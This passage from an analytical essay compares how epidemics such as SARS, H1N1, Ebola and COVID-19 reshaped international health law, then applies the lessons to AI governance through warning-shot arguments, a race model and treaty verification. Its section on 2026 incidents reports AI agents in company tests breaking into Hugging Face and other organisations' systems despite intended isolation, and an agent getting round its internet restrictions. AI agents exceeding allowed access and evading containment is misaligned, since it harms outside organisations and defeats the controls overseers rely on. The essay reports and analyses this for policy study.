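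H5N1 could also have made agreement harder. SARS did not come from an exported product, so a government could report it without facing an immediate ban on its goods. Davies and colleagues note that it is harder to reward openness with restraint when a disease is closely tied to a traded product such as poultry. A government with a large poultry industry might expect an early report to ruin its exports even if no pandemic followed. Critics they cite believe that some Asian governments became more guarded about reporting in the early months of H5N1. If so, a few governments had reason to fear the duty to report, although the outbreak made it more attractive to most others.

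Records that scholars have not yet examined closely could provide better evidence of H5N1's influence. If the virus kept governments negotiating, delegates' statements and their instructions from home should mention influenza more often as cases rose between November 2004 and May 2005, and governments should be found to have conceded difficult points soon after alarming news. The instructions would be more convincing evidence than the statements, because a delegate can mention influenza to put pressure on others without being worried about it.

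Another test would be how the positions of particular countries changed. If the fear of a pandemic was decisive, governments that SARS had barely affected should have become more willing to compromise after January 2004. If delegates were mainly working to a deadline, their concessions should have had little connection to the news from Asia. The deadline explanation fits the February session, which stalled partly because some delegates lacked instructions. That looks more like a failure to prepare for fast progress than a response to any disease.

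H5N1 probably made adoption in May 2005 somewhat more likely, but it is difficult to show that governments would have missed that date without it. They already had an almost finished text, a deadline and the recent example of SARS. Influenza would have mattered more if the May session had failed, because the growing alarm over H5N1 in late 2005 and early 2006 would have given governments a strong reason to try again. They might then have adopted the Regulations a year later.

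Whelan suggests that the prospect of a pandemic could unite governments more easily than an actual outbreak, because their common purpose may have depended on facing a very great but still unspecific threat. Once a particular disease affects some countries more than others, they have different interests to defend. In the spring of 2005 nobody knew where a pandemic would begin or whom it would hurt most, so each government could expect to need the others' warnings. The threat was already specific for poultry exporters, who knew what H5N1 was costing them.

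## What later epidemics show

If a fast epidemic that costs rich countries money is enough to change international health law, governments should have changed it again after 2005. Three later epidemics killed many more people than SARS, and two of them spread worldwide. Only COVID-19 led governments to make important changes to the 2005 Regulations, and those changes were much smaller than the ones made after SARS.

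| Epidemic | Size | Hardest hit | Main reforms proposed | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | 774 deaths | East Asia, Toronto | A duty to report any dangerous event | 2005 Regulations |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009–10 | About 18,500 deaths confirmed by laboratories; later estimates of 150,000 to 575,000 | Worldwide | An emergency fund and reserve health workforce | No change to the Regulations; a separate scheme for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines |
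| Ebola, 2014–16 | About 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone | Emergency staff and money for WHO; penalties for excessive travel bans | A new WHO emergency programme and fund; no change to the Regulations |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | More than 7 million reported deaths | Every region | Stronger powers for WHO; a treaty; fairer access to vaccines | Amendments in 2024; a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, not yet in force |

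### Indonesia's refusal to share samples

The dispute now holding up the Pandemic Agreement began before any of these later epidemics. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to WHO's laboratory network free of charge, and the network had passed them on to vaccine manufacturers. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, which had by then killed more people there than anywhere else. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that a foreign company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would never get.

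Scientists needed the samples to check whether the virus was adapting to humans, so critics accused Indonesia of endangering everyone. But Indonesia's legal position was fairly strong, because Article 7 of the 2005 Regulations required countries to share only health information, not samples. Fidler noted in the online magazine Think Global Health in 2024 that the Regulations also gave poorer countries no claim to vaccines or drugs in an emergency. A country that reported an outbreak could ask others to limit their trade bans, but it could not ask for a share of the medicines its information helped produce.

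Indonesia agreed in 2007 to resume sharing virus samples, though it sent few. The Assembly opened negotiations that May and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. The Framework works through binding contracts, though it is not a treaty. A vaccine manufacturer that wants virus samples from WHO's network must choose from a list of contributions, such as donating at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO. The Framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

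### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) compares the first weeks of the response with the rules article by article. Mexico's surveillance system picked up unusual numbers of cases on 18 March. In mid-April, after a few days of discussion with PAHO, Mexico reported a possible emergency of international concern, and on 18 April the United States reported two infected children in California. A week later the Director-General declared the first emergency of international concern. In 2003 WHO had needed a Saturday press conference to alert the world to SARS, but by 2009 it could reach every government through a national contact.

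Mexico and the United States reported an outbreak that was likely to reduce their trade and tourism. This supports the view that governments had come to accept the duty to report, although a virus spreading through California could hardly have stayed secret for long.

Governments were much worse at restraining their reactions. Some advised against travel to North America, though WHO had not. Others stopped buying American pork, despite WHO's statement that cooked pork did not transmit the virus. Some quarantined North Americans who had no known exposure. Katz also suspected that some countries were slow to admit the virus was spreading within their borders.

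A committee of experts reviewed the response and warned in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. It proposed a reserve of health workers and a $100 million emergency fund. Governments created neither at the time. By then most people remembered the pandemic as mild, and critics were accusing WHO of exaggerating it. The virus had spread faster than SARS and hit rich countries, so those two features cannot be enough to bring about new law. The one scheme governments adopted in 2011 had been under negotiation since the dispute with Indonesia, which fits the idea that a crisis mainly helps proposals that already exist.

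### Why Ebola changed WHO but not the Regulations

Ebola broke out in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified it until the following March. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency of international concern until 8 August 2014, when more than 900 people had died. Unlike Brundtland in 2003, Chan had clear authority, but she hesitated to use it. Fidler attributes such reluctance in general partly to the Regulations, which offer no warning milder than a declared emergency.

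The World Bank put the economic losses from Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone at 2.8 billion dollars, a far larger share of their income than Hong Kong had lost to SARS. Rich countries had only a handful of cases, but they were frightened enough that the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace. The United States, Britain and France sent troops or medical teams.

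Governments then reorganised WHO, creating an emergency fund in 2015 and a single emergency programme with its own staff and budget in 2016. Reviewers had also proposed graded alerts and possible penalties for governments that imposed excessive restrictions, as about a quarter of WHO's members had done, but neither proposal became law.

One reason is that the text of the Regulations had not been the main problem. They already required the three countries to detect and report Ebola, and allowed Chan to declare an emergency. The expert committee that reviewed them in 2016 blamed poor implementation and advised against major amendments. WHO could also get new staff and money without asking almost two hundred governments to accept new duties.

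According to Fidler, calls for amendments after both 2009 and 2014 also often raised the fear that new negotiations would weaken the best parts of the 2005 text, such as WHO's right to use unofficial reports. In 2003, supporters of the 1969 Regulations had much less to lose from renegotiation.

The penalties would probably have failed anyway, because they would have bound the governments that closed their borders, and those governments had suffered little from Ebola. India had faced the same obstacle after the plague in Surat.

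### The amendments of 2024

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than SARS. It has killed about nine thousand times as many people, counting only reported deaths. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020, whereas Lee and McKibbin estimated that SARS cost about 0.1 per cent of world output.

In May 2021 an independent panel that WHO had set up at the Assembly's request recommended letting WHO publish information about an outbreak without the affected government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The panel also supported a new treaty. Governments began separate negotiations on a treaty and on amendments to the 2005 Regulations, and submitted about 300 proposals for the amendments. Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe some of the boldest in *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* (2024). African governments wanted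 a mechanism to allocate medical products during an emergency, along with open prices and shared technology.

The Assembly adopted a much weaker package by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Their main provisions were these:

- The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and more serious kind of emergency of international concern.
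- Each state must name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations.
- A committee of all the parties meets every two years to discuss implementation.
- A new financial mechanism looks for money to help poorer countries build their capacities.
- Equity and solidarity join human rights among the principles of the Regulations.

Fidler thinks these changes are modest. A Director-General could already declare an emergency over a pandemic, as happened in 2009 and 2020, and the new label adds no duties. The committee must be "non-punitive", but earlier reviews of the Regulations had worked in much the same way. Rich countries do not have to pay into the financial mechanism, and their duty to help others obtain medical products applies only "subject to applicable law and available resources". The changes omit the panel's proposals on publication and investigations, although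 China's early conduct had been one of the main complaints.

Others rate the amendments more highly. Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues (2025), in *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*, welcome both the amendments and the draft treaty. They point out that during COVID-19 governments closed borders against WHO's advice and rich countries refused to support its schemes for sharing vaccines. They think a committee that helps governments comply is more useful than one that confronts them, and that international duties could help underfunded health services get domestic funding. Forman and colleagues call the new language vague and regret that it does little about travel restrictions, but think the principle of equity could eventually reshape the Regulations.

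These judgments partly depend on what one compares the amendments with. They fall far short of the 2005 reform, but they could also have undone some of it. By 2024 many politicians were attacking WHO as a threat to sovereignty, yet governments kept the duty to report and WHO's right to use unofficial information. Fidler himself thinks this deserves as much praise as the changes do. It is also fairly good evidence that SARS had a lasting effect on governments' views, since they had an easy opportunity to weaken these rules two decades later, although a government may keep a rule on paper that it expects to break when necessary.

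### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Unlike the Regulations, it is a convention, so it will bind only states that ratify it. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force and has none. Governments postponed the hardest subject, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex, and they cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

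The Agreement sets out the basic exchange. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. But Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from an outlet hostile to the Agreement, points out that the unfinished annex has to define which manufacturers take part.

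Much of the dispute concerns genetic sequences. In 2006 Indonesia could withhold a physical sample, and the 2011 influenza scheme attached its contracts to such samples. Today a company can begin designing a vaccine from a downloaded sequence. According to the July 2026 Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to sequences. WHO could not then tell who had used a sequence and owed something in return. Supporters of open databases reply that registration and contracts would slow research when speed matters most.

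African governments have proposed a "federated" system to solve this problem. Countries or regions would keep their own pathogens and data, and a manufacturer would get access only after accepting the holder's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports Pakistan's response to the objection that companies can obtain sequences anyway. Pakistan said that finding data somewhere is different from having lawful, traceable access, and that countries will share faster if they can see what comes back. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said nobody wanted to depend on "charity" in the next pandemic. Its health minister had made much the same complaint twenty years earlier.

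Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the Assembly gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own scheme. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both access and benefits, with three more rounds planned for January, February and March 2027. The co-chairs were optimistic, but they had also been optimistic in May and July.

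The United States will not be part of the result for now. It left WHO on 22 January 2026 and has "no plans of rejoining", according to an official quoted in The Federal's *US completes exit from WHO, rules out rejoining under Trump order* (2026). It also rejected the 2024 amendments. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to three to adopt a non-binding declaration welcoming the Pandemic Agreement. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* reports that the United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it. Earlier US objections included the declaration's references to the talks on the annex.

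This was a sharp reversal. The United States had supported the 2005 Regulations under presidents of both parties. In 2024 Fidler considered it the winner of the negotiations on the amendments, because it had kept the surveillance duties it valued and accepted no serious new obligations. The American government changed after that, with no further change to the text.

### Unknown threats and present ones

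In March 2007, while Indonesia was withholding its samples, Whelan suggested at a meeting in Geneva that an unspecific threat unites governments more easily than a present one. She doubted that anyone could recreate the common purpose of 2005, even during a specific health emergency.

The Indonesian dispute fits her suggestion well. In 2005 H5N1 threatened to cause a pandemic that could start anywhere. By 2007 it was killing Indonesians in particular, while the companies best able to make a vaccine were elsewhere. Ebola fits too, since it devastated three countries and barely touched most others. During COVID-19 every country faced the same virus, but governments with vaccine contracts gave priority to their own people.

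But the history of the Pandemic Agreement is a problem for the simplest version of her idea, that an unspecific threat is enough to unite governments. If it were, the talks should have become easier as COVID-19 receded and the next pandemic was once again unknown. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, and governments still cannot agree on the annex.

The explanation covers more cases if it is modified to say that governments agree more easily when they do not know which side of a rule they will be on. In 2005, a duty to report outbreaks looked fair to most countries because any of them could be the source of the next one, or be harmed by another country's failure to report it. With rules about vaccines, governments know their side in advance, since Germany has large manufacturers and Somalia does not, whatever the next pathogen is. The same idea would also explain why the 2005 Regulations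 left out money for poorer countries, since everyone knew who would have to pay.

This version can also be tested within a single crisis. COVID-19 led the same governments, with the same memories of the pandemic, to negotiate on both reporting and benefits. The core reporting rules survived easily, while the rules on benefits are still unfinished. However, this explanation was made after the fact. It will look much weaker if governments agree by May 2027 on an annex that really binds manufacturers and rich countries, without a new outbreak pushing them into it.

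### Why a much larger shock produced less reform

One reason COVID-19 led to less reform than SARS, despite being a larger shock, may be that SARS had already led governments to make the easier changes. In 2003 they could greatly improve the rules by agreeing to report new diseases and letting WHO use information from the internet. Most of the changes that remained in 2020 required rich countries to give up money or medicines, or all countries to admit investigators.

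COVID-19 also left WHO in a weaker position, because its staff could not claim a success as they had after SARS. WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that the American health department blamed WHO for declaring an emergency too late and for praising China despite evidence that China had suppressed information. In 2020 President Trump wanted reforms to strengthen the Regulations, but his government eventually chose to leave WHO. A failure can thus discredit the organisation that would have to carry out the reform.

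The public had also taken little interest in the talks of 2004 and 2005, and Whelan thought this had helped the talks. By 2021 hundreds of millions of people had lived through lockdowns, and many suspected that a treaty would let WHO impose more. WHO had never had the power to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, but negotiators added an article saying that it could not.

Unlike in 2003, governments also had no workable plan ready. The closest thing to a plan for sharing vaccines was the influenza scheme, which did not cover coronaviruses. Governments had to work out a much broader system while still arguing about who had behaved badly.

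These reasons all applied at once, so it is impossible to measure how much each one mattered. The lack of a plan cannot explain everything, since the talks have now lasted almost five years, longer than WHO took to develop its 2002 proposals after the failed syndrome trial. The conflict over who pays and who benefits seems the most important reason, because it best explains why governments agreed on some parts and not others.

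### Signing the rules and carrying them out

Even the 2005 Regulations look less impressive given what governments did after adopting them. Fewer than a fifth of the 194 member states had the required capacities by the June 2012 deadline, according to Braden and colleagues. Many lacked trained staff, surveillance or laboratories that could identify a range of new pathogens. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were still badly unprepared when Ebola arrived.

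Diplomats can finish a text in a few weeks of negotiations, while ministers still remember an epidemic, but carrying it out takes much longer. Building a laboratory network takes many annual budgets, and finance ministers have to approve the later ones long after the epidemic is over. SARS made governments willing to promise surveillance systems in 2005, but it could not make them pay for those systems in 2011. The poorest countries lacked money more than willingness, because they had accepted duties they could not afford and nobody was obliged to help them.

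WHO also has trouble finding out how well governments comply. Governments assess their own capacities every year, and visits by outside experts are voluntary. Even an independent assessment may not predict how a government will behave. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second in the world for preparedness. Both then had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

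Compliance has been weakest on travel and trade. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and quickly reported it. Within days, dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa, although WHO advised against it and the variant was already spreading elsewhere. South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for its openness, a complaint India could also have made in 1994.

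## Which shocks could lead to an agreement on AI

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a "warning shot", an accident short of catastrophe, will change what governments are willing to do after arguments have failed to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) traces this prediction to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and describes it as the expectation of a "Chernobyl moment" that leads to global cooperation. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the gloomier prediction that AI mistakes will go on killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

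History gives some support to the idea that a shock could lead to an agreement on AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major changes to the institutions of world order come only after a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First World War.

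SARS would fit this list, though it was a far smaller crisis. But the list pairs existing institutions with the crises behind them, so it leaves out crises that changed no rules, such as the Nipah outbreak. Chesterman mentions that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer but have struggled to act on climate change, despite fairly clear scientific agreement. He expects AI to be harder still, because it changes fast, there is no consensus about it and governments are even less willing to work together.

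### A race that a warning would not slow

Tan thinks a warning shot would change little by itself. He bases this on a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human mental work at superhuman speed. The first state to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying the system, π is the chance that the system is safe, and D is what each state loses if the system is unsafe. Tan assumes that π grows with the time spent on safety research, so a state that hurries makes a disaster more likely.

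If the leader takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, because a system that escapes control in one country would ruin the other as well. A government deciding whether to go first compares the two payoffs, and subtracting one from the other gives

leader − follower = πV − I

D has disappeared, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 20 and the chance of safety is 80 per cent.

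| | Disaster costs each state 200 | Disaster costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected prize | 80 | 80 |
| Each state's expected loss from a disaster | 40 | 200 |
| Leader's total, after the cost of 20 | 20 | −140 |
| Follower's total | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 60 | 60 |

The leader expects to gain when a disaster causes damage of 200. When the damage is 1,000, the leader expects a heavy loss but deploys anyway, because the follower would lose 60 more. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the disaster. With these numbers, leading beats following once the prize is worth more than 25, but the leader expects a gain only if the prize is worth more than 75 when the damage is 200, or 275 when it is 1,000. Someone who cared equally about both states would wait for a prize of 125 or 525, respectively.

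In this model, a warning shot that convinces both governments that the harm from a disaster, D, would be 1,000 rather than 200 has no effect on the race unless each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. In that case, it can speed the race up. Suppose a government puts the chance of safety at 80 per cent for its own system and 70 per cent for the other side's. It then believes that going first lowers everyone's risk. This extra reason to race is worth a tenth of D, so it grows with the harm the government expects from a disaster, and the warning shot raises it from 20 to 100.

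Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains. A more destructive war therefore makes striking first less attractive. In his AGI race, waiting gives no such protection.

### What the result depends on

The model compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that both states hold back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation that includes this possibility and reaches the opposite result. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

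To see why, suppose each state gets 0 if both wait and has an even chance of becoming the leader if both race. The table uses the same invented numbers to show what one government expects from each choice.

| Cost of a disaster | This government's choice | If the other waits | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Wait | 0 | −40 |
| 200 | Race | 20 | −10 |
| 1,000 | Wait | 0 | −200 |
| 1,000 | Race | −140 | −170 |

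If the expected loss is 200, a government does better to race whatever the other government does. If it is 1,000, each government does better to do the same as the other, whether that is waiting or racing. A warning shot that raised the expected loss from 200 to 1,000 would therefore make an agreement to wait possible, as long as each side believed the other was keeping it.

Tan replies that the RAND model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each government assumes the other will keep going. The two models differ mainly on whether rivals in a race can still come to trust each other to stop. That depends more on how well each can check what the other is doing than on how frightening the accident was.

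The assumption that the winner takes everything is equally important. If the follower were sure of half the prize, nobody would gain by going first. In the example, a guaranteed share of 40 per cent would make the leader wait when the prize is 125 and a disaster means a loss of 200. A share of about 48 per cent would do so when the prize is 525 and the loss is 1,000. Nobody knows whether the winner of a real race would take everything, but governments may act as if it would. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump said in November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence".

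D also cancels only if a disaster hurts both states equally, which is more plausible for human extinction than for the smaller accidents that people call warning shots. One of Tan's examples, an AI system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, would mostly hurt the country that installed it. Tan accepts that losses could differ, and one of his remedies would deliberately make them differ. A developer would deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if they released a system without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice D, which nobody could pay if D is the loss from global ruin, but he thinks a smaller one would still slow the race.

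A warning shot would also give governments evidence about π, which does not cancel. It would reveal at least as much about how likely a disaster is as about how bad one could be, although Tan treats it mainly as evidence of severity. If the estimated chance of safety in the example fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the advantage of leading would fall from 60 to 30. If the chance fell below 20 per cent, the advantage would vanish, because a state has little reason to be first with a system that will probably not obey it.

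Even Tan accepts that a shock could lead to an agreement if it were severe enough to make governments introduce such deposits or share the prize. Governments had no incentive of this kind to overcome in the case of SARS. They hid outbreaks to protect their trade, but no state could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals by letting an epidemic spread, so expecting greater harm from epidemics gave them a straightforward reason to cooperate.

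### The conditions of 2003

SARS led to new rules in circumstances that were unusually favourable. AI meets only some of the same conditions.

| Condition | SARS, 2003 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in powerful states | Yes, in Canada and much of East Asia | Security breaches, but no known loss on that scale |
| A visible gap in the rules | SARS was not on the list of three diseases | Few binding international rules of any kind |
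| Harm traced to concealment | China's silence and false figures | No comparable case |
| A drafted text | WHO's proposals of 2002 | Many researchers' proposals, which differ widely |
| A trusted body able to act | WHO | None |
| A simple way to bind states | Regulations that bind all members except those that opt out | None, though fewer states would have to agree |

The gap in AI rules is obvious, but it is too wide for one amendment to fill. According to a 2024 United Nations count cited by Chesterman, only seven wealthy states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred others had joined none. In 2003 a delegate could point to a list of three diseases and explain what was missing, whereas governments would first have to agree on what to regulate in AI. Chesterman thinks the main omission is a firm limit on AI that people could not control or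 contain, and that existing law on human rights and product liability can deal with much of the rest.

Many drafts of an AI agreement already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that researchers and campaigners have published since 2023. Most would regulate AI models whose training uses more than a certain amount of computation, because more computation tends to produce more capable models. But the suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals would also allow only an international laboratory to train the largest models, and some would ban the very largest. Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computation limit and could stop development.

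None of these drafts has the standing of WHO's 2002 paper, which governments had requested from an organisation that almost every state had joined. They may also resemble WHO's failed draft of 1998 more than its later one. A limit on computation is easy to state, as reporting by syndrome was, but it may work badly in practice. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the limit would need constant revision. The tests meant to show whether a model is dangerous are still immature, and Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that these tests cannot certify a system as safe.

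Drafters have also paid little attention to how restrictions would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and finds that none sets conditions for lapsing entirely. This matters more for AI, because signatories might forgo large economic gains for as long as a limit lasted. Finke suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a leading data centre.

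No organisation could respond to an AI accident as WHO responded to SARS in March 2003. A few companies own much of the relevant knowledge and equipment, and they decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Governments have power over the companies, their markets and their supplies, but Chesterman sees no common plan among those who hold these different kinds of power. Several countries founded AI safety institutes after a summit in Britain in 2023. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and the next major summit, in 2025, promoted "AI Action" and dropped the emphasis on safety.

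No international body can adopt AI rules that bind every member except those that object, as WHO can for health. A treaty on AI would need each state's consent, and the United States could decline. An AI agreement could be easier than the 2005 Regulations only in that it would not need nearly two hundred governments. An epidemic can start in any country, but only a few countries can currently build the most advanced AI. In Finke's scenario the signatories are the members of NATO and China, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover most of the leading developers.

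### Why compliance is harder to check

A large outbreak is hard to hide because doctors, patients and relatives see it, but few outsiders would notice a dangerous training run inside a data centre. A government that broke an AI agreement would have a better chance of keeping it secret than China had with SARS in 2003, and more to gain from secrecy.

The computer chips are easier to watch because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors could count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. They would have more trouble detecting better algorithms or training data, which Finke expects to keep improving AI even under a strict limit on computation.

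Arms control agreements depend heavily on inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. IAEA inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear work, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can inspect any member. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it took defectors to expose the secret Soviet programme. Even the IAEA needed help with Iran, where an opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

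Inspections are also hard to agree on and to sustain. The United States rejected an inspection plan under the biological convention partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI companies would have the same objection. Under the first START treaty on nuclear arms, American and Russian inspectors watched some of each other's weapons plants around the clock. But that access depended on political relations. In 2022 Russia stopped inspections under a successor treaty, and the following year suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

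Finke assumes that signatories would have no technical way to stop each other's AI development and would comply mainly out of fear for their reputation. China's conduct after SARS suggests that this fear is a weak safeguard when a government expects to keep its secret.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 offer an early test of the warning-shot idea. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, and an Australian government portal was also breached. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

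The companies responded first. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

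The United States and China had also begun to talk about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported an exchange on the subject during trade consultations shortly before Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September. The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November.

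On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to let the two countries warn each other directly of serious incidents and compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither this article nor those by VOA and NPR mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met on time.

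These agreements commit the two governments to very little. VOA notes that no written statement from the summit contained the understanding on military AI. China's news agency reported only that Xi wanted both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

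It is also uncertain how much the July intrusion contributed to any of this. Chesterman saw signs of a change in attitudes to AI risk in mid-2026, after Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview raised fears about cybersecurity. If so, the change began before the attack on Hugging Face, much as the Executive Board had approved a plan for new health regulations before the first SARS alert. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September and went further in November. By then he was also dealing with midterm voters who opposed the unlimited building of data centres, and with a growing number of technical failures in the United States, over which he had replaced his cyber director. The NPR report does not attribute the failures to AI.

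Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries' data centres. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump as being open to regulation unless it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is consistent with Tan's claim that a warning shot does not stop the race, although one year with a few limited incidents is a weak test of it.

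The pattern also fits an idea adapted from Whelan, that governments agree more easily when they do not know whether a rule will help or hurt them. Either country could cause the next AI accident or suffer from it, so both can see why a channel for warnings would be useful. But a limit on development would mainly restrict the leader, and both governments believe they know which country is ahead. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

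Several things that mattered in 2003 were missing. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so no foreign government had a complaint like Singapore's against China, though the Australian breach came closer to producing one. The companies also disclosed incidents themselves, which was better conduct than China's but left supporters of a duty to report without an obvious offender to point to. Governments may see less need to require disclosure when companies volunteer it, even though the next company may not.

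### What different shocks might produce

A cross-border economic shock would affect trade and investment much as SARS did. Tan imagines an AI trading agent, told only to maximise returns, that manipulates prices and sets off a worldwide panic. A market crash in London caused by a program in New York would create much the same grievance as SARS did in Singapore, which had no control over the source of its losses.

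The response might still be narrow. Canada reacted to SARS partly by creating a new national health agency, and Peru took its complaint about cholera restrictions to trade officials. Financial regulators already have rules, staff and international committees, so they could restrict automated trading without regulating AI development. A general agreement would be more likely if the same kind of failure occurred in several industries in quick succession, or if nobody could find the cause for some time.

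Of the possible shocks, a concealed accident would most directly strengthen the case for a duty to report. Suppose a laboratory lost control of an AI system and said nothing for weeks, and foreign hospitals or banks suffered damage that an early warning could have prevented. The laboratory's government would be in much the same position as China in April 2003, and other governments would have a clear example of what to forbid.

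Chernobyl supports this comparison. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the reactor accident in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They moved quickly partly because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines the year before. But the convention did not limit the use of nuclear power, and it let each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A "Chernobyl moment" for AI could likewise lead to prompt reporting of civilian accidents without ending military secrecy or the AI race.

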